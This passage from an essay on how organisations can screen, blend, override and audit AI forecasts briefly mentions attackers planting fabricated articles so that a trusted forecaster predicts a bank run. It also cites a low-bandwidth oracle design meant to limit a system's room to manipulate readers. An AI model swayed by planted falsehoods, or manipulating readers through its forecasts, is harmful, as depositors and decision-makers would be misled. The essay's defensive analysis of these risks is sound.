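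That last claim goes too far. Metaculus's bots caught up with professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, which the bots could hardly have affected. But the hiring example is a good reason not to accept accuracy alone as a defence of a system that makes decisions about people. Véliz accepts predictions about populations, for public health or supply chains, and objects to those about individuals. The prediction of a bank run doesn't fit this division well, because it is about thousands of depositors and could ruin all of them.

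Outsiders could also exploit a trusted forecaster's influence. The models tested earlier treated most fabricated articles as true, so someone who wanted to cause a run on a bank might plant a false story for the forecaster to find. If the forecaster then publicly predicted a run, depositors might withdraw their money.

### A practical screen

Before relying on or releasing a forecast, an organisation should ask who will see it, whether they can change the outcome by acting on it, and whether the rationale pushes them towards an action.

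| Forecast | Who sees it | Can they change the outcome? | Does the rationale push them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's deliveries next quarter | One small investor | Hardly | It makes no difference to deliveries |
| Colds halving by 2040 | The funder | Yes, by funding the project or refusing | Yes, towards refusing |
| A run on a named bank | The public | Yes, within hours | Yes, if it says whose deposits are uninsured |

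The Tesla forecast passes and the other two fail. In unclear cases, the organisation can ask the system, in separate sessions, how likely the event would be if the published forecast were 10%, 50% or 90%. In the bank example, this check would cost $24, and answers of 18%, 50% and 82% would show that the forecast strongly influences the event. Answers within a point or two of each other suggest that the forecast is safe to treat as ordinary. This is only a rough check, since models are poor at conditional questions.

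When a forecast fails, the organisation should replace it with a separate forecast for each response it is considering. The funder would ask how likely colds are to halve with the money and without it, instead of using the 7%. These forecasts have to be causal, not just conditional.

The bank-run forecast should go privately to the regulator, who can prevent the run, because depositors who see it can only make the run worse. If the organisation has to publish something, it can leave out the rationale. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits a system to a short list of permitted answers to reduce its room to manipulate readers. Readers then can't check the reasons, though, and even a bare number can start a run. If more than one forecast would be true once published, a named person should choose between them and record why.

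Forecasts that fail the screen also don't belong in the system's accuracy record. The organisation can judge accuracy on forecasts it kept sealed until the outcome was known, and judge warnings by whether they led to a better result. If the regulator acts on a warning that the bank has a 90% chance of failing and the bank survives, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.81, but that is no reason to retrain the system to stop giving such warnings.

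## Deciding when to follow, blend or override the forecast

Suppose the system gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040, and the funder's own panel of doctors gives 20%. The funder can follow one of them, blend the two numbers, or overrule the system because somebody knows a fact it lacks. In public contests, the best systems are about level with the best human forecasters, and a few of those people told Astral Codex Ten that they were no longer confident of beating the bots. These results don't settle the funder's choice, because most organisations employ neither the best systems nor the best forecasters. The right blend depends on how accurate the system and the panel each are, and how far they make the same mistakes.

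### Choosing the weights

Call the distance between a forecast and the true probability its error, and suppose that neither side's errors lean high or low on average. Let a² be the variance of the AI's errors, h² the variance of the expert's, and ρ the correlation between them. A blend that gives the AI a weight of w and the expert 1 − w has an error variance of

w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)ρah

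which is smallest when

w = (h² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah).

If the AI's variance is 0.010, the expert's is 0.020 and the correlation is 0.5, then ρah is 0.00707 and the AI's weight, w, is 0.01293 / 0.01586, or about 82%. The funder's blend of the AI's 7% and the expert's 20% would then be 9.4%.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the AI | Error variance of the best blend | Error variance of a plain average |
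|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.0067 | 0.0075 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 0.0082 | 0.0093 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.0095 | 0.0110 |
| 0.71 | 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |

The AI alone has a variance of 0.010, so a plain average does worse than the AI once the correlation ρ passes about 0.35. The expert's forecast gets a positive weight only if ρ is below a/h, which here is √(0.010/0.020), or 0.71. Above that, the formula gives it a negative weight, which moves the combined forecast away from the expert's number. A negative weight shouldn't rest on a rough estimate, so zero is safer.

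Xu et al. point out that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates what the group already has. In this example, an expert with twice the better expert's variance (0.040) but no correlation with the AI would reduce the blend's variance to 0.008, compared with 0.0095 using the better expert. That's a reason to ask the doctors for their forecasts before they see the system's.

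An organisation can estimate the weight from resolved questions without knowing any true probabilities. For each question, it calculates D, the AI's forecast minus the expert's, and R, the outcome minus the expert's forecast. The best weight is the sum of D × R divided by the sum of D², limited to the range from 0 to 1. Luck in the outcomes inflates the apparent correlation between two forecasters' errors, as it did for the AI systems compared earlier, but it cancels out of this calculation. To check that the blend helps, the organisation can leave out one question at a time, fit the weight on the rest, and score the blend on the omitted question.

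The estimate of the best weight is very noisy. With the variances above and an average Brier score of 0.15, 100 resolved questions give a 95% range of about 0.6 either side of the estimate, which is almost no information. Even 400 questions give 0.3 either side. But precision hardly matters. Using 70% when the best weight is 82% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0002, so a sensible guess, revised slowly, is good enough.

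Alur and colleagues fitted weights like these to the AIA Forecaster and market prices. On heavily traded markets, the AI got 33% of the weight and the price 67%. The blend scored 0.106 (lower is better), compared with 0.126 for the AI and 0.111 for the price. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI got 87%, and the blend did worse (0.079) than the AI alone (0.075). This may be because the AI had already used the market price. The score reported for a version that was shown the price is also 0.075, compared with 0.085 for a version that wasn't.

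*ForecastGym* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The market scored 0.176, where lower is better, and an average of four models scored 0.219. A blend with half the weight on the models scored 0.189, and one with 20% scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone. A curve through these scores is lowest when the models' weight is just below zero, so the models added no useful information to the market price. The best weight evidently depends on the system, the questions and the rival forecast, so an organisation can't simply adopt one from another paper.

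In the 82% example, the expert's work improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0005. It's hard to justify the expense of a panel that only supplies a number for the blend. People have to contribute in some other way, by working with the system, knowing things it doesn't, or checking it.

### Whether people still add accuracy

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of people working with an AI, is now mostly of historical interest. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to behave like a superforecaster. Others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group got a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The superforecaster assistant cut people's errors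 by 24% relative to the control group, and the overconfident one cut them by 28%.

The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance, and it depended on one question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People don't seem to have copied the bad assistant blindly. When the researchers asked it directly about the migrants, its answer was 471% too high, yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group. But the trial compared people using a strong model with people using a weak one, so a buyer can't tell from it whether people did better than a good system would have done alone.

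In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) made that comparison in a small pilot on 30 live Polymarket questions. Participants worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts. Ming then sorted those who had AI help by how they used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
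| Used the model to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The average score for all 42 people with AI help works out to about 0.136, barely better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. Nine people did better than the best models, which scored 0.046. Ming reports that these nine scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives, and that intelligence didn't predict accuracy among everyone with AI help.

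I wouldn't base a hiring policy on results from nine people. They worked in teams, so their results may amount to three or four independent ones, and people who reason well with a model might have forecast well anyway. Some of the numbers are also odd. People who supposedly adopted the model's answer did worse than even the weakest model (0.071), and those who checked a guess did worse than someone would by answering 50% every time. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

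A third trial involved business judgement. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models and people ranked 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result. Three experts with MBA training and backgrounds in fields such as investment scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 people with management experience scored 0.19. Whether averaging Gemini's ranking with the best expert's would have helped depends on how similar the two were. The experts' rankings had correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 with those of the top models. At 0.58, a plain average would have had a correlation of about 0.67 with the result, worse than Gemini alone, but at 0.2 it would have reached 0.77. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the three experts to average in.

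*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the field, finds that combining people and machines often improves accuracy, but that researchers still know too little about managing trust and correlated errors. Good Judgment also argues for combining superforecasters with AI. It has a commercial interest in that view, but may well be right. None of these three trials paired superforecasters with a leading commercial system. The evidence suggests that when ordinary staff use a good system but set the final forecast themselves, the result is usually less accurate than the system's own forecast.

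### Broken legs

The classic argument for overruling a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical and statistical prediction in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because it was fitted to people without broken legs. But people see such exceptions too often. Most of the circumstances that make a case feel like an exception either don't matter much or are already reflected in the average.

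For decades, companies have used software to forecast sales from past sales, and managers have then met to change the forecasts for reasons such as a planned promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected over 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes helped more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

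*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version, gives the details. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

| Change to the forecast | Mean error before and after | Median error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, raised | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Three manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
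| One retailer, raised | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| One retailer, lowered | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward changes improved the typical forecast, but some were so wrong that average accuracy fell. At the retailer, small upward changes were in the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, while large downward changes were in the right direction 82% of the time. The obvious explanation is optimism. People need a much stronger reason to forecast bad news about their own product than to forecast good news. A funder who likes a project and wants to raise its 7% forecast should consider whether optimism is the reason.

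These managers also knew important facts every month that their software had missed, an advantage that users of an AI forecaster mostly lack. The software used simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which can't take account of news about a promotion. An AI forecaster with web search has probably found anything public, so the facts it lacks are mainly private ones, such as unpublished trial results or a colleague's plan to resign. Good overrides should therefore be rarer with these systems than they were in the supply chain, though nobody seems to have measured this in an organisation that uses one. The closest evidence comes from Ming's nine guess-checkers, and their results don't favour overriding.

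### Trusting too little and too much

People also overrule systems for worse reasons. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both make the same mistake.

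A system that forecasts probabilities will have some misses even if it is perfectly calibrated. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand what record would make it drop the system, and keep to that standard after a memorable miss.

A footnote in Logg (2019) points out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although people cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. The experiments that Jennifer Logg ran with Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, although experienced forecasters gave it less. The two findings are compatible. A new user may trust the system too much at first, then trust it too little after its first embarrassing failure, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

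*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Letting staff move a probability by up to two percentage points would worsen the expected Brier score by at most 0.0004 if their changes were pure noise. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting if they would otherwise ignore the system. The change could do more harm for a forecast like 7%, where two points could decide whether the project gets its money.

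### A protocol for overrides

An organisation can get most of the benefit of its experts' knowledge, and limit the damage from their hunches, with a few rules:

1. Experts record their forecast and main reason before they see the system's. The recorded number goes into the blend unchanged.
2. Anyone who wants to override the blend has to name the missing fact and give evidence for it. "It feels too low" doesn't count.
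3. A second person checks that the fact is true and that the system didn't already have it.
4. The organisation gives the fact to the system and runs it again. If the new forecast takes proper account of the fact, it replaces the old one in the blend and nobody needs to override anything.
5. If people still disagree, a named person decides and records the final number next to the system's, the experts' and the blend.
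6. The organisation scores the overrides as though they came from a separate forecaster, and compares them with what the blend would have scored on the same questions.

The first rule is a bit like what Ming's worst group did, since they also started with their own guesses. But under this rule, people don't set the final number by themselves after consulting the model.

The third rule has to come before the fourth because language models are too easy to persuade. The forecaster in the Goodfire and Eternis study accepted most of the fabricated articles it was given, so a jump in the forecast after someone supplies a "fact" isn't evidence that the fact is true. The rerun should also be compared with one that uses an irrelevant document of the same length, as in the audit of the cold forecast. Sixteen runs of each version would cost $256.

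When a fact is too confidential to send to a vendor, the organisation can adjust the odds by hand. If the doctors have seen private trial data that are three times as likely if colds will halve as if they won't, the odds triple and the probability rises from 7% to 18%. Writing down the factor of three also lets other people challenge a specific number.

Scoring overrides for accuracy takes a long time. Suppose every override moves a forecast from 30% to 50%, and 50% is exactly right. Each one improves the expected Brier score by 0.04, but outcomes vary so much by chance that it would take about 200 resolved overrides to detect the improvement reliably. Most organisations won't have that many for years. In the meantime, they can check within weeks how often the fact given to justify an override was true, and how often the system really lacked it. Someone who keeps citing facts that were already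 in the system's sources should lose the right to override.

### How much checking a decision needs

Checking takes money and time, so a user has to decide how much is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder is considering a $20 million grant for the cold project and values a halving of colds at $400 million. The grant is worth making if it raises the chance of a halving by more than five percentage points. The system forecasts a rise of nine points, and the funder's expert forecasts a rise of one. The system's record doesn't cover questions like this one, so the funder gives the system only a 60% chance of being right and the expert the other 40%.

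The expected increase is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 points, worth $23.2 million, so making the grant immediately has an expected gain of $3.2 million. It would gain $16 million if the system is right and lose $16 million if the expert is right.

Now suppose the funder can pay for checks that point to the right side 80% of the time. The funder makes the grant if they favour the system and refuses if they favour the expert. The expected gain becomes

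0.6 × 0.8 × $16m − 0.4 × 0.2 × $16m = $6.4m

so the checks are worth up to $3.2 million. The two evidence tests described earlier for the cold forecast came to about $1,400 in runs. Even if they were much less reliable than 80%, it would be silly to skip them.

If the funder can pay in stages, the checks matter less. Say the first $2 million pays for a pilot that is also right 80% of the time, and the funder can then keep the other $18 million. The plan's expected gain is $5.5 million without any checks beforehand and $6.4 million with them, so the checks are now worth about $0.9 million.

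For a grant a thousandth of the size, with everything else in proportion, the same checks would be worth $3,200 if the decision were final and about $880 if the funder could stop after the pilot. If the checks cost $1,400, the funder should pay for them only if the decision is final, and otherwise go straight to the pilot.

A funder who was already 82% sure of the system shouldn't pay for these checks, whatever their size. Even if the checks favoured the expert, the funder would still be 53% sure that the system was right, the expected increase would be 5.3 points, and the grant would go ahead. An audit is useful for a decision only if some result would change it, so it's worth identifying that result before ordering the audit.

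### Keeping people who can forecast

So far we have considered only how much experts improve the forecast, but Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for its effect on the people who take part. He compares handing it to an AI to having a language model write your essay. The result may be excellent, but you miss the thinking that drafting requires. A good scenario-planning exercise gets experts and decision-makers to work through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

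This doesn't show that people should make the final forecast, since an organisation can run the exercise and then use the system's number. But organisations seldom keep paying for exercises whose results they ignore. A more practical problem is that the same people forecast and audit. Auditors have to notice when a rationale counts the same delay twice, or recognise a genuine broken leg, meaning a decisive fact the system missed. These are forecasting skills, and it's hard to see how anyone would keep them by reading finished forecasts.

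There isn't much direct evidence yet on how quickly such skills fade. Ming measured brain activity in seven volunteers, and a signal sometimes used as a sign of mental effort was about 43% lower in those who mostly adopted the model's answers. Ming calls this observation incidental and the measure contested, and it concerns effort on the day, not lasting skill. In a related test, another 30 people worked with a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Those who would otherwise have copied a model's answers did no better than people without AI (0.149), and participants rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Such a tool may be good training, but few people would choose it for daily work.

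A heavy user's errors will probably also become more like the system's. In the earlier example, if the correlation between the expert's errors and the AI's rises from 0.5 to 0.71, the expert's weight falls from 18% to zero, even though the expert is no less accurate. The blend would then be no better than the AI alone, and the expert would be less likely to spot the AI's mistakes.

The easiest safeguard is to have experts forecast a random sample of perhaps 50 questions a year without AI help, and to score their forecasts. These forecasts also supply the data for the blending weights and give an early sign of rising correlation. They are a weaker test of skill. By the earlier sample-size formula, with a standard deviation of 0.15, 50 questions can't reliably reveal a gap between the experts and the market price smaller than about 0.06. New staff should make more of these unaided forecasts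 than senior staff, because new staff have never had to forecast without the system.
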